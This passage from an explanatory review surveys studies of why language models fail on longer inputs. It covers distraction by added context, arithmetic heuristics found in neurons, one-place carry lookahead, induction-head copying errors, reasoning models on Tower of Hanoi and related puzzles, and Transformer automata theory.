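Accuracy also fell when the team replaced the irrelevant text with spaces, so the text was not the whole cause. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, a model correctly computed that x2 was 100, then wrote that x3 could not be found because x2 was unknown.

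The team then blocked attention to the inserted tokens, so that the model could attend only to the information and the question, and the only difference from the short problem was the distance between them. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy still fell by 50 points from 97% on the variable sums and by 19.6 points from 86.1% on school mathematics. The accuracy of a second open model, Mistral-7B, fell by 34 points from 66% on the sums and by 15.1 points from 64.5% on school mathematics.

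In another experiment, Du and colleagues put the spaces at the beginning, so that the information came directly before the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. They conclude that length alone can harm performance, regardless of distance or distraction.

But the team never removed both causes in the same experiment. The information was still far from the question when they blocked attention to the inserted spaces, and the model could still attend to the spaces when they moved the information next to the question. Llama and Mistral use a positional encoding that makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, so if the team had put the spaces first and also blocked attention to them, the calculation would have been almost the same as for the short problem. The results therefore suggest two causes, long distances and attention spread over too many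 tokens, more than an effect of length itself.

Neither cause involves word overlap, since the question and the evidence stayed the same. A preference for nearby evidence might count as a shortcut, because related facts usually appear close together in ordinary text. But a shortcut should predict which wrong answer a model gives, as question-word matching does, and these experiments measured only how often the models were wrong.

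The models also kept the ability to solve the problems. When Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem from that copy alone, its accuracy on school mathematics with 26,250 inserted tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, compared with its ordinary score of 70.6% on the short problems.

Larger commercial models were less sensitive. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the variable sums with up to 30,000 spaces. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points, while Gemini gained about 6. The results for Claude are less reliable because the paper lists identical figures for the variable sums and the programming problems, probably due to a copying error.

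### Longer passages that also change the task

Adding text can also make a shortcut stop working. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a passage of up to 256 tokens containing the answer to a question, then added unrelated passages until the text reached 2,048 tokens. Accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD and from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.

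Dhara and Sheth suggest that irrelevant text dilutes attention. In their simplest model, the share of attention on the relevant passage is its length divided by the total length, and the chance of correctly answering a question that needs *k* facts is proportional to that share raised to the power *k*. Lengthening the input from 256 to 2,048 tokens would then reduce accuracy by a factor of 8 for questions that need one fact and 64 for those that need two. The actual losses were about 10% on SQuAD and 47% on HotpotQA, so the model correctly predicts only that the second loss is larger.

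A shortcut could also explain the difference. The team built each 256-token passage around the answer, so a HotpotQA passage may leave out a second document that the question depends on. A model could still succeed by choosing the only name or date of the right type. This shortcut fails when additional passages bring in more names and dates, as it does in the hard questions of Lai and colleagues. If models used this shortcut, the difference came from the number of candidates rather than the number of tokens. Adding text without names or dates would test this.

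In *Context Is Not Comprehension*, Pan and Williams (2025) changed the wording as well as the length. They started with nested calculations such as MAX(SUM(2, 1), 4) and had language models turn each one into a story of about 10,000 tokens. In the story, an engineer might record one crate in the morning and two more later, call the total the "daily cell intake", and then compare it with four. The story never gives the intermediate results.

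Gemini 2.5 Pro solved all 1,000 of the bare calculations but only 55.3% of the stories. DeepSeek V3 fell from 93.7% to 25.1%. GPT-4.1 started much lower and fell from 38.6% to 32.2%.

These drops do not show that a shortcut failed on longer problems, because the stories also require a model to do things the bare calculation does not: find the numbers, recognise the operations from their descriptions and remember what each invented name refers to. Some stories may also misdescribe their calculation, even though Pan and Williams had a language model check them. Comparing the long stories with equally disguised short ones would show how much of the drop comes from length.

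## Inside pre-trained language models: the rules found by dissection

Most of the reading-comprehension studies inferred a model's rule from its mistakes. Researchers can also look for the rule inside open models, whose weights anyone can download. Bai and colleagues did this with small networks they had trained only to multiply. Pre-trained language models are harder to analyze because they learned arithmetic along with everything else in a vast collection of text.

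### How to test what a network computes

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used three common methods to find out how a model arrives at correct answers, such as 158 for "226 − 68 =".

They trained probes to read the answer from the model's hidden vectors. In Llama 3 8B, an open model with 32 layers, the probes succeeded only at the last position and only from about layer 16 onwards. As in the permutation experiments, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. It can also miss information in a form it can't decode.

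They also used activation patching, the method Li and colleagues used to study permutations, which copies activity from one run into another. If copying a component's output from a run on 21 + 17 into the run on 226 − 68 makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component carries information that affects the answer. But this doesn't show that the component does the subtraction, because one that only passes on the number 226 can have the same effect.

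Ablation removes a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many problems. If accuracy drops more than it does when researchers remove other components of the same size, the model depended on that component. If accuracy stays the same, the component may still matter, since another part of the network may do the same job. Researchers can also test whether a set of components is enough on its own by replacing the outputs of all the others with their averages.

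None of these methods produces a rule, so researchers have to guess one and then check whether it predicts what happens when they interfere with the network.

### Neurons that respond to patterns in numbers

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used arithmetic problems that applied the four basic operations to whole numbers from 0 to 300 and had answers short enough to fit in one token. They examined the models' internals only on problems that the models answered correctly.

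In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer. An MLP works through thousands of neurons, each of which contributes its own fixed vector to the output:

MLP output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_N v_N

Here h_n is how strongly neuron n responds to the problem, and v_n is a vector that can raise or lower the scores of possible answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. The team measured this by dividing the correct answer's score by the highest score of any answer, so a wrong answer counted almost as much as a correct one if the correct answer scored nearly as high.

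When they plotted each neuron's response against the two numbers in the problem, most of the important neurons followed simple patterns:

- Range neurons respond when one of the numbers or the result lies in an interval, such as results from 150 to 180.
- Remainder neurons respond to numbers that leave a certain remainder, such as results divisible by 8.
- Digit-pattern neurons respond to particular digits, such as a 6 in the tens place of the result.
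- Identical-operand neurons respond when both numbers are the same. In subtraction, they raise the score of 0.

Each pattern only narrows down the answer, but a few together can determine it. Three numbers between 150 and 180 end in 8 (158, 168 and 178), and only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If neurons for these patterns all respond to 226 − 68, their contributions add up and 158 gets the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

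In Llama 3 8B, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one pattern. The criterion was lenient, since a match required only a 60% overlap between the problems that activated the neuron most and those that fitted the pattern. For a pattern such as "the first number is even", an unrelated neuron would overlap by about 50% by chance.

The team then removed all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on problems that fitted the pattern, and less on other problems. Each problem fits several patterns, so the remaining neurons could often still produce the answer. When the team removed neurons from all the patterns that fitted a problem, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number from patterns that did not fit. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer left almost no correct answers.

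This is good evidence that the neurons produce the answers, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't calculate those answers in an orderly way. The team classified many of these neurons partly by how much they raised the score of the correct answer. Removing such neurons would ruin the output of any method, including long addition.

The team analysed only problems that the models solved correctly, so the heuristics explain more of some models' arithmetic than of others'. Llama 3 8B solved 97% of the additions and 84% of the multiplications, but Pythia solved only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions. The problems Llama got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker.

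### Other descriptions of the same neurons

The same neurons also take part in other kinds of problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared bare calculations, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models and found a core set of important neurons that all three formats share. When Llama 3 8B solved a problem in one of the other formats but failed on the bare calculation, they copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none.

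They conclude that most failures come from wrong activity in a shared circuit. But the copied activity already contained the correct answer, so the repair shows only where the model writes its answer, not where the error began. The patterns also varied more across formats than the neurons did. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that the bag of heuristics is organised by digit position, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. In one example, the model was given 347 + 231 = 578, and the researchers replaced the activity of its units group with the activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The model then answered 573, so only the last digit changed. Such swaps changed only the targeted digit in 7.5% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the model, the operation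 and the digit. The groups were large, and in Llama 3 8B about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of them.

On this view, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 detects a hundreds digit of 9. This interpretation fits some heuristics but not others, since divisibility by 8 depends on a number's last three digits together. The digit groups also leave out carrying, an essential part of addition. When the new units digits should have produced a carry, the model usually changed the units digit but not the tens digit, so it must work out carries elsewhere.

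Other researchers describe numbers inside language models as waves. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) represents a number a by its size, a, together with

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With T = 10, the two values place the number a on a clock face with ten hours, where 7, 17 and 27 share a position. Adding 8 to 7 moves the hand forward eight hours to 5, which is the last digit of 15. The wave with T = 100 does the same for the last two digits, and a itself gives the rough size.

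*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found similar waves in the later layers of GPT-J and Phi-2, another open model. It also reports that all the addition errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10. This is consistent with the models calculating the last digit separately, but it is weak evidence for waves, because a mistake in any column except the last makes the answer wrong by a multiple of 10, whatever the method.

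Nikankin and colleagues consider the wave account correct but incomplete. The two accounts overlap a good deal, because a remainder neuron responds to a pattern that repeats at regular intervals, as a wave does.

### Whether a set of heuristics can be an algorithm

A method made of many separate rules can still be exact, although Nikankin and colleagues contrast a bag of heuristics with a robust algorithm. For example, the remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 fully determine any whole number from 0 to 1,000, and the remainders of a sum follow from those of the numbers added. A network that detected these remainders perfectly would make no mistakes on sums up to 1,000, and its set of independent heuristics would also be an exact algorithm.

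But 1,001 has the same three remainders as 0, so the network would need new detectors for larger sums, whereas long addition handles them by repeating the same step for each extra column. Within a fixed range, then, a large enough set of heuristics need not differ in kind from an algorithm. The difference appears when the numbers grow, as it did for the parity networks that looked up the count of ones. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* tested only problems within a fixed range, so its results can't show how the models' heuristics would perform on longer numbers.

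### Looking one place ahead for a carry

Longer sums raise the same difficulty as the binary successor task in natural order, because the model has to choose the first digit before it has written any of the others. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3, so the answer begins with 3 or 4, depending on the carry from the tens. The tens digits add up to 9, the only total for which that carry depends on the units. Since 7 + 5 = 12, the units carry into the tens, the tens carry into the hundreds, and the answer is 402.

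Two random digits add up to 9 in 10 of the 100 possible cases, so looking one place to the right settles the carry 90% of the time. Looking two places ahead leaves it uncertain only when both columns add up to 9, which happens in 1% of cases. Suppose a model looks a fixed number of places ahead, guesses at random when the carry is still uncertain, and makes no other mistakes. The table shows its chance of getting a whole sum of two random numbers right:

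| Digits in each number | One place ahead | Two places ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 63% | 96% |
| 20 | 38% | 92% |
| 40 | 14% | 83% |

A test on three-digit numbers would hardly reveal the two-place rule, although it fails on about one in six sums of 40-digit numbers.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models look one place ahead. They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models that write one digit at a time, on five sets of 100 sums. This table shows how often the first digit of the answer was right:

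| Sum of the tens digits | Carry from the units | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | No | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Below 9 | Yes | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| 10 or more | No | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| 9 | No | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

Nearly all the errors occurred where the one-place rule predicts them. But when the tens digits add up to 9, the models were right in 71% to 86% of cases, while random guessing would be right only half the time, so they must have some information about the units digits.

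Probes gave similar results. While Mistral and Gemma were generating the first digit, probes could read the tens digit of the answer from the models' hidden vectors much better than the units digit, which they got right less than 24% of the time. However, a model only has to compute whether the units produce a carry, so a probe for the carry itself would have been a more direct test.

For random digits, the rule would get the first digit right in 95% of ordinary sums of this size. *The Lookahead Limitation* predicts 97.4%, which is close to what the models achieved, but it treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when 9 is the most common. The models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%, and three of the four scores were above 95%, which again suggests that they do somewhat better than the rule.

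Carries get larger and harder to predict as more numbers are added. When a model adds four numbers, the carry into a column can range from 0 to 3, so looking one place ahead is not enough when that column's digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. With random digits, this happens in 30% of cases for four numbers and 90% for ten. The team tested sums of 2 to 11 three-digit numbers. When the prompt included a worked example, accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts, though the models did somewhat worse than predicted on the longest sums.

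Short look-ahead explains only some of the errors on these problems. Given a worked example, Gemma got 98% of two-number sums completely right but only about 55% of four-number sums. In the four-number sums, it got the last digit right 73% of the time, even though no carry affects that digit.

Llama 3 8B can write three digits as one token, and it got the first digit right in every three-digit sum where the tens digits added up to 9. But the problem returned with six-digit numbers, whose sums take two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, the hundreds digits add up to 9 and the tens digits produce a carry, so the model has to look two places ahead to get the thousands digit, the last in its first token, right. Its accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in sums like this.

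The one-place rule is a statistical shortcut that relies on the next column usually determining the carry. The evidence for it comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered without writing out steps. Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

### Which limits pre-training removes

Pre-training might overcome limits that appear in small Transformers trained on a single task. To test this, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave pre-trained models ten simple tasks in *Born a Transformer*. Four involved copying a string, forwards or backwards, with or without repeated tokens. In the other six, the model had to find a given token in a string and return the token to its left or right. If the given token occurred several times, the instructions specified whether to use the first or the last occurrence.

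C-RASP is a formal language for predicting which tasks Transformers can carry over to longer inputs. It predicts that a model will succeed when tokens don't repeat or when it has to find the first occurrence of a token, and fail when it has to copy repeated tokens or find the last occurrence. It also predicts that direction makes no difference.

Repeated tokens make copying difficult for Transformers because they often copy with induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. In the string *a b c a d*, *a* comes before both *b* and *d*, so this method doesn't determine which one to write after *a*.

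The pre-trained models did not match the predictions closely. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, tested on strings of 10 to 50 tokens, copied forwards nearly perfectly even when tokens repeated. They did poorly at finding the first occurrence, which is easy according to the theory. They were also consistently better at returning the token on the right than the one on the left, and at copying forwards than backwards.

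The models also had difficulty with repeated tokens in longer texts. When they copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin-style filler text, nearly all their errors began just after a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph. Such tokens are common in filler text, which repeats a small stock of words, so some errors would start there by chance. Still, the near absence of errors elsewhere fits the induction-head explanation.

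To separate the effects of pre-training from those of the architecture, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. They shifted the positions at random during training, as Liu and colleagues did, and counted only runs that had fully learned the training data. The model had perfect accuracy on the six tasks where C-RASP predicts success and lost accuracy on the other four. The difference between left and right largely disappeared.

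The team also examined attention heads to explain the difference between forward and backward copying. Ablating the induction heads ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying. Ablating heads that copy the preceding token had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened those heads, which suggests that ordinary text had given the model too little training in using them.

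Fine-tuning could correct a bias that came from pre-training, but it did not remove the failures that theory predicts on longer inputs. The evidence for this is strong for the fine-tuned GPT-2 model, whose results matched the prediction on all ten tasks, but much weaker for the general claim that pre-training cannot overcome these limits, because the team fine-tuned only one model. The Llama and Qwen models copied short strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly, so pre-training can at least extend the lengths at which a model succeeds.

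## Reasoning models on puzzles of growing size

The pre-trained models in these studies answered without writing out any steps. Reasoning models, which companies began to release in late 2024, first write a chain of thought that can run to thousands of tokens. Companies train them with reinforcement learning that rewards chains ending in a correct answer.

Like a scratchpad, a longer chain of thought gives the model more sequential steps, and the model can also go back if it finds a mistake. Failure on a long problem is then less likely to come from having too few layers and more likely to come from accumulated errors. The model can also stop too early or run out of space.

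Tests of deployed models show how often the models fail but much less about why. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether a problem is larger than those in training. Outsiders also can't examine the hidden vectors of a closed model. Some systems can run code, so a correct answer may come from a program instead of the network.

In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without tools on newly generated problems. On the ten hardest types of task, GPT-5 scored 71.7% with a calculator, code execution and web search, and 50.3% without them. Its smallest version, GPT-5-nano, scored 69.8% with tools and 22.3% without. The two models look almost equal on the main leaderboard, which lists their scores with tools.

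The leaderboard also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 56.2% on the hard tasks and doesn't mention tools. In the separate comparison of tools, Gemini scored 42.1% without tools and 56.4% with code execution, so the leaderboard score may have been obtained with code execution.

### Four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

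- In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty cell. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump over one checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
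- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order and may move only the top block of a stack.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves for size n | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Roughly proportional to n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to n | By 30 blocks |

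The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. None of the models had tools. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model gave 25 answers for each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and an answer with even one illegal move counted as wrong.

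On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and produced shorter outputs. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both types scored close to zero.

The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but shorter ones as they approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though most had plenty of tokens left. The drop in length was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the drop reflects a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales. It could also be a habit learned in training, such as stopping early on long tasks, and token counts can't distinguish the two explanations.

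The team then put a method for solving the puzzle into the prompt. Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. They take this as evidence that the models have trouble not only finding the steps but also carrying them out. This is reasonable for Tower of Hanoi, where the method determines every move. The method for Checker Jumping only tells the model to try possible moves and backtrack, so the model still has to do the whole search.

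### Objections and replies

The best-known criticism is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment of a few pages dated a few days after the Apple paper became news. According to its acknowledgements, the language model Claude Opus did most of the writing. Lawsen supplied the main idea and ran the experiments, described in the comment as preliminary. In a later version, Lawsen corrected the calculation of how many tokens a solution needs.

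That calculation concerns whether the models had enough room to write out their answers. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, so only the first fits within the 64,000-token limit. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550, so the limit can't explain the collapse at that size. The revised comment argues instead that models cut their lists short to avoid writing too much, as one model wrote in its output.

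Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models usually made a wrong move long before the end. With ten disks, the first error typically came around move 100 of 1,023. This answers the objection well, because a model that merely stopped early would leave a short list of correct moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the same objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. Their description mentions no tools. Gemini still began to fail at about eight disks, so long outputs were not the only problem. However, the eight-disk puzzle still required 255 correct moves, so the model had just as many chances to make an error.

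Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" but gives no figures, and acknowledges that there were too few trials for a strong statistical test. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data. Writing the program shows that a model can state the rule, but not that it can follow the rule through the 32,767 moves the program prints.

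The objection about River Crossing was correct. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original paper counted those cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the test to fewer than six pairs. They point out that accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where the boat holds two and a solution exists.

But that result doesn't extend to all reasoning models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had little trouble with puzzles that used a boat for two. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. It had much more trouble with puzzles that had four or five pairs and a boat for three.

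These results also support Lawsen's objection that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. With a boat that holds four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings, but they repeat the same simple pattern. With five pairs and a boat that holds three, far fewer sequences of moves are safe.

Lawsen makes a similar point about Blocks World, where the prompt asked for the shortest solution although the simulator accepted any correct one. Finding the shortest solution is computationally much harder.

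Shojaee and colleagues agree that you can't compare puzzles by the number of moves. In their tests, models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves but failed at River Crossing puzzles that needed about 10. They suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few in training. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies that trained the models can check it.

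Another objection is that language models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so a longer answer gives more opportunities for an unlucky choice. To remove this effect, the Apple team ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes it always choose the most probable token. Its performance then collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of puzzles with random choices, and at four blocks in Blocks World, where it had solved 44.1%.

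Unlucky sampling was therefore not the main cause. But the test doesn't rule out accumulated errors, though the team's conclusion might suggest that it does. At temperature zero, a model still makes a mistake whenever its most probable token is wrong, and a longer solution has more places where this can happen.

### Errors at particular steps

In newer experiments on single moves, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models a complete strategy for Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping. In one method, they asked for each move in a separate request that contained only the current position. The models had to give the move and the resulting position without using tools. They included OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both at low reasoning effort, and the open models Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

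In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time at any step. Errors like these are easy to correct by asking for the same move several times and taking the most common answer. Pushkin and Abbé cite an earlier system that completed a million-step Tower of Hanoi task without an error by using single-step requests and voting.

Voting worked less well for Checker Jumping. Most steps caused almost no errors, but a few had error rates above 50%. This happened for o4-mini with 12 or more checkers of each colour and for GPT-5.2 with 15. When the most common answer at a step is wrong, taking more votes does not correct it. The difficult steps differed between models, so they are not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

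At these steps, the models usually chose a legal move but wrote down the resulting position incorrectly because they miscounted a long row of checkers of the same colour. In the most difficult steps, o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Llama and Qwen models had similar trouble copying text with repeated tokens. Pushkin and Abbé suggest giving every checker its own number, like the disks in their Tower of Hanoi prompts, but they did not test this.

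The models could often get through a difficult step if they started earlier. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, and every time when it started two steps earlier. The team's method, which combines overlapping eight-move runs when single-step answers disagree, raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76% with 13 checkers of each colour.

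These experiments explain a collapse in accuracy better than an accuracy curve can. As the puzzle grows, its rules stay the same, but the rows of identical checkers get longer, and the models copy them unreliably. A model could therefore have learned the right strategy and still fail at every large puzzle.

### Generated problems of different sizes

*BeyondBench* covers more tasks but gives less detail about each error. Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models on 44 types of task, leaving out problems whose solutions would exceed a model's output limit. Most of the open models did well on Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks but failed completely with six or more. The longer output of reasoning models delayed failure but did not prevent it. In a seven-disk puzzle, which needs 127 moves, ordinary models typically made their first error at move 23 and reasoning models at move 89.

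Other tasks show no such collapse. On cryptarithmetic puzzles, in which letters stand for digits, the open model GPT-OSS scored 78.0% with short words and 90.4% with longer ones. Longer words add constraints that can help rule out wrong digits. In graph colouring, which requires neighbouring points to have different colours, its accuracy fell from 100% with 12 points to 77% with 40. The leaderboard mentions tool use only for the GPT-5 family.

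Companies have since released much stronger models than any in these tests. The 2025 scores are best read as a record of earlier models, and even the GPT-5.2 results come from its low-effort setting.

### Long arithmetic and accumulated errors

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that errors on long, repetitive tasks come from small inaccuracies in attention that add up until the model writes a wrong token. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with thinking enabled, and usually took 200 samples at each problem size. Their description of the setup doesn't mention tools.

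One of their tests is a better-controlled version of Tower of Hanoi. They always used ten disks and varied only how many of the first moves the model had to give. The disks had random labels, so a memorised list of moves would not work. The prompt also included a rule for choosing the disk from the move's number in binary. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

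Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased. It closely followed a curve that Raju and Netrapalli had derived from their account of attention errors. They fitted two numbers in the curve separately for each model and task. They conclude that the collapse comes from accumulated small errors rather than from a failure of reasoning.

The curve also fit the results when the models multiplied 7,869 by increasingly long numbers. GPT-3 had failed on multiplication problems larger than those in its fine-tuning data, but these models' performance declined smoothly as the numbers got longer. A smooth decline is consistent with accumulated errors, but it could have other causes, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit the declines that many of them would produce.

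Raju and Netrapalli tested their explanation more directly by having Gemini Flash rewrite the numbers as polynomials, which labeled each digit with its place. Flash then did better than Gemini Pro did with the ordinary prompt. The labels may have helped Flash attend to the right digits, as the researchers intended. But the prompt also gave Flash a different way to multiply, which could explain the improvement instead.

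### When a collapse points to a shortcut

A learned shortcut should make a model fail on particular problems, such as the all-ones numbers in the binary successor task. A curve of accuracy against size averages over all problems of a given size, so it can't show which ones the model fails. Tower of Hanoi is especially uninformative because the standard starting position gives only one puzzle for each number of disks. Researchers could learn more by testing models on many starting positions that require the same number of moves.

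One detail in the Apple results is harder to explain by accumulated errors alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without tools, made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with all 1,023 moves of the 10-disk solution, which take the top 10 disks to the same peg. If Claude had followed one procedure with a constant error rate, the two extra disks should have made no difference that early.

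Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models apply their strategies inconsistently at different sizes. Claude may have relied on a remembered solution for the smaller puzzle, which would be a kind of shortcut. But it also had longer positions to keep track of with 12 disks, and with 25 answers per size, chance could have affected the results.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on addition are clearer evidence that a model's method can change with problem size. When it added two numbers of equal length, its errors varied so erratically with length that Raju and Netrapalli's curve did not fit them at all. They suspected that the model used different procedures for different lengths. When they told it to break the numbers into digits and follow one set of steps, its accuracy fitted the curve. This supports their suspicion, but they did not identify the procedures it had used before, so it is unknown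 whether any of them was a shortcut.

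## Theory of what Transformers can represent and what training finds

A trained network that fails on long inputs might have succeeded with different weights. Only a proof can show that no weights would work, and a proof can also show that weights that work exist even if no training run has found them. In 2022, Liu and colleagues proved four theorems about how many layers a Transformer needs to simulate automata.

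### Composing steps in pairs

Their first theorem shows that a Transformer can simulate any semiautomaton with |Q| states on strings of length T, using depth O(log T), vectors of length O(|Q|) and an MLP of width O(|Q|²). O(log T) means at most a constant times log T.

A walker stands on a row of four cells with a wall at each end. R moves it one cell to the right and L moves it one cell to the left, but a move into a wall has no effect. A recurrent network would process the moves R L R R L R L L in eight updates. The Transformer construction instead combines tables that list where the walker ends up from each starting cell. The table for R is 2, 3, 4, 4, and the table for L is 1, 1, 2, 3.

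| Round | Moves | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 | From cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | R R | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | L R | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | L L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | R L R R | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | L R L L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | All eight | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

To combine two tables, you look up each result from the earlier one in the later one. For example, the first four moves lead from cell 2 to cell 4, and the last four lead from cell 4 back to cell 2.

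In the Transformer, each round takes one layer. At the eighth position, attention fetches the table one position back in the first round, two back in the second, and four back in the third, and each time the MLP combines it with the table already there. The other positions do the same in parallel, so the network computes the state after every move. Doubling the length adds only one round, so 1,000 moves take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

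### Counters and memories

For many automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow as the input gets longer. The second theorem builds on a 1965 result by Krohn and Rhodes, who showed how to break automata into simple components, much as a whole number breaks into prime factors. An automaton is solvable if it can be built from just counters that wrap around after a fixed number of steps and memory units that keep a value until a new one overwrites it. The components form a cascade, in which each one receives the input and the states of the components before it.

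For example, suppose a piece moves around a ring of four places, numbered 0 to 3. "Advance" moves it one place in its current direction, and "reverse" changes the direction. One component counts the reversals modulo 2, which gives the direction. The next adds 1 for each advance in the original direction, subtracts 1 for each advance in the opposite direction, and keeps the total modulo 4. After advance, advance, reverse, advance, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so a piece that started at 0 ends at 1.

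A Transformer can implement either kind of component in one layer. It implements a counter much like it solves parity in one layer, and a memory unit by attending to the most recent write. The whole cascade has depth O(|Q|² log |Q|), regardless of the string's length.

The guaranteed width is less practical because it includes |Q| raised to a power of order 2^|Q|. With four states, this is 4¹⁶, or about 4 billion, even if the unknown constant in the exponent is 1. Some automata, such as the ring, need far less width.

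The MLP's width also has to grow in proportion to T, because it stores a remainder for every possible count. The theorem allows a separate network for each length, so longer strings can have wider MLPs. A trained network has one MLP of fixed width, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network that is exact on 40 symbols will also work on 41. MLP units with a periodic response, such as a sine wave, would remove the need for extra width.

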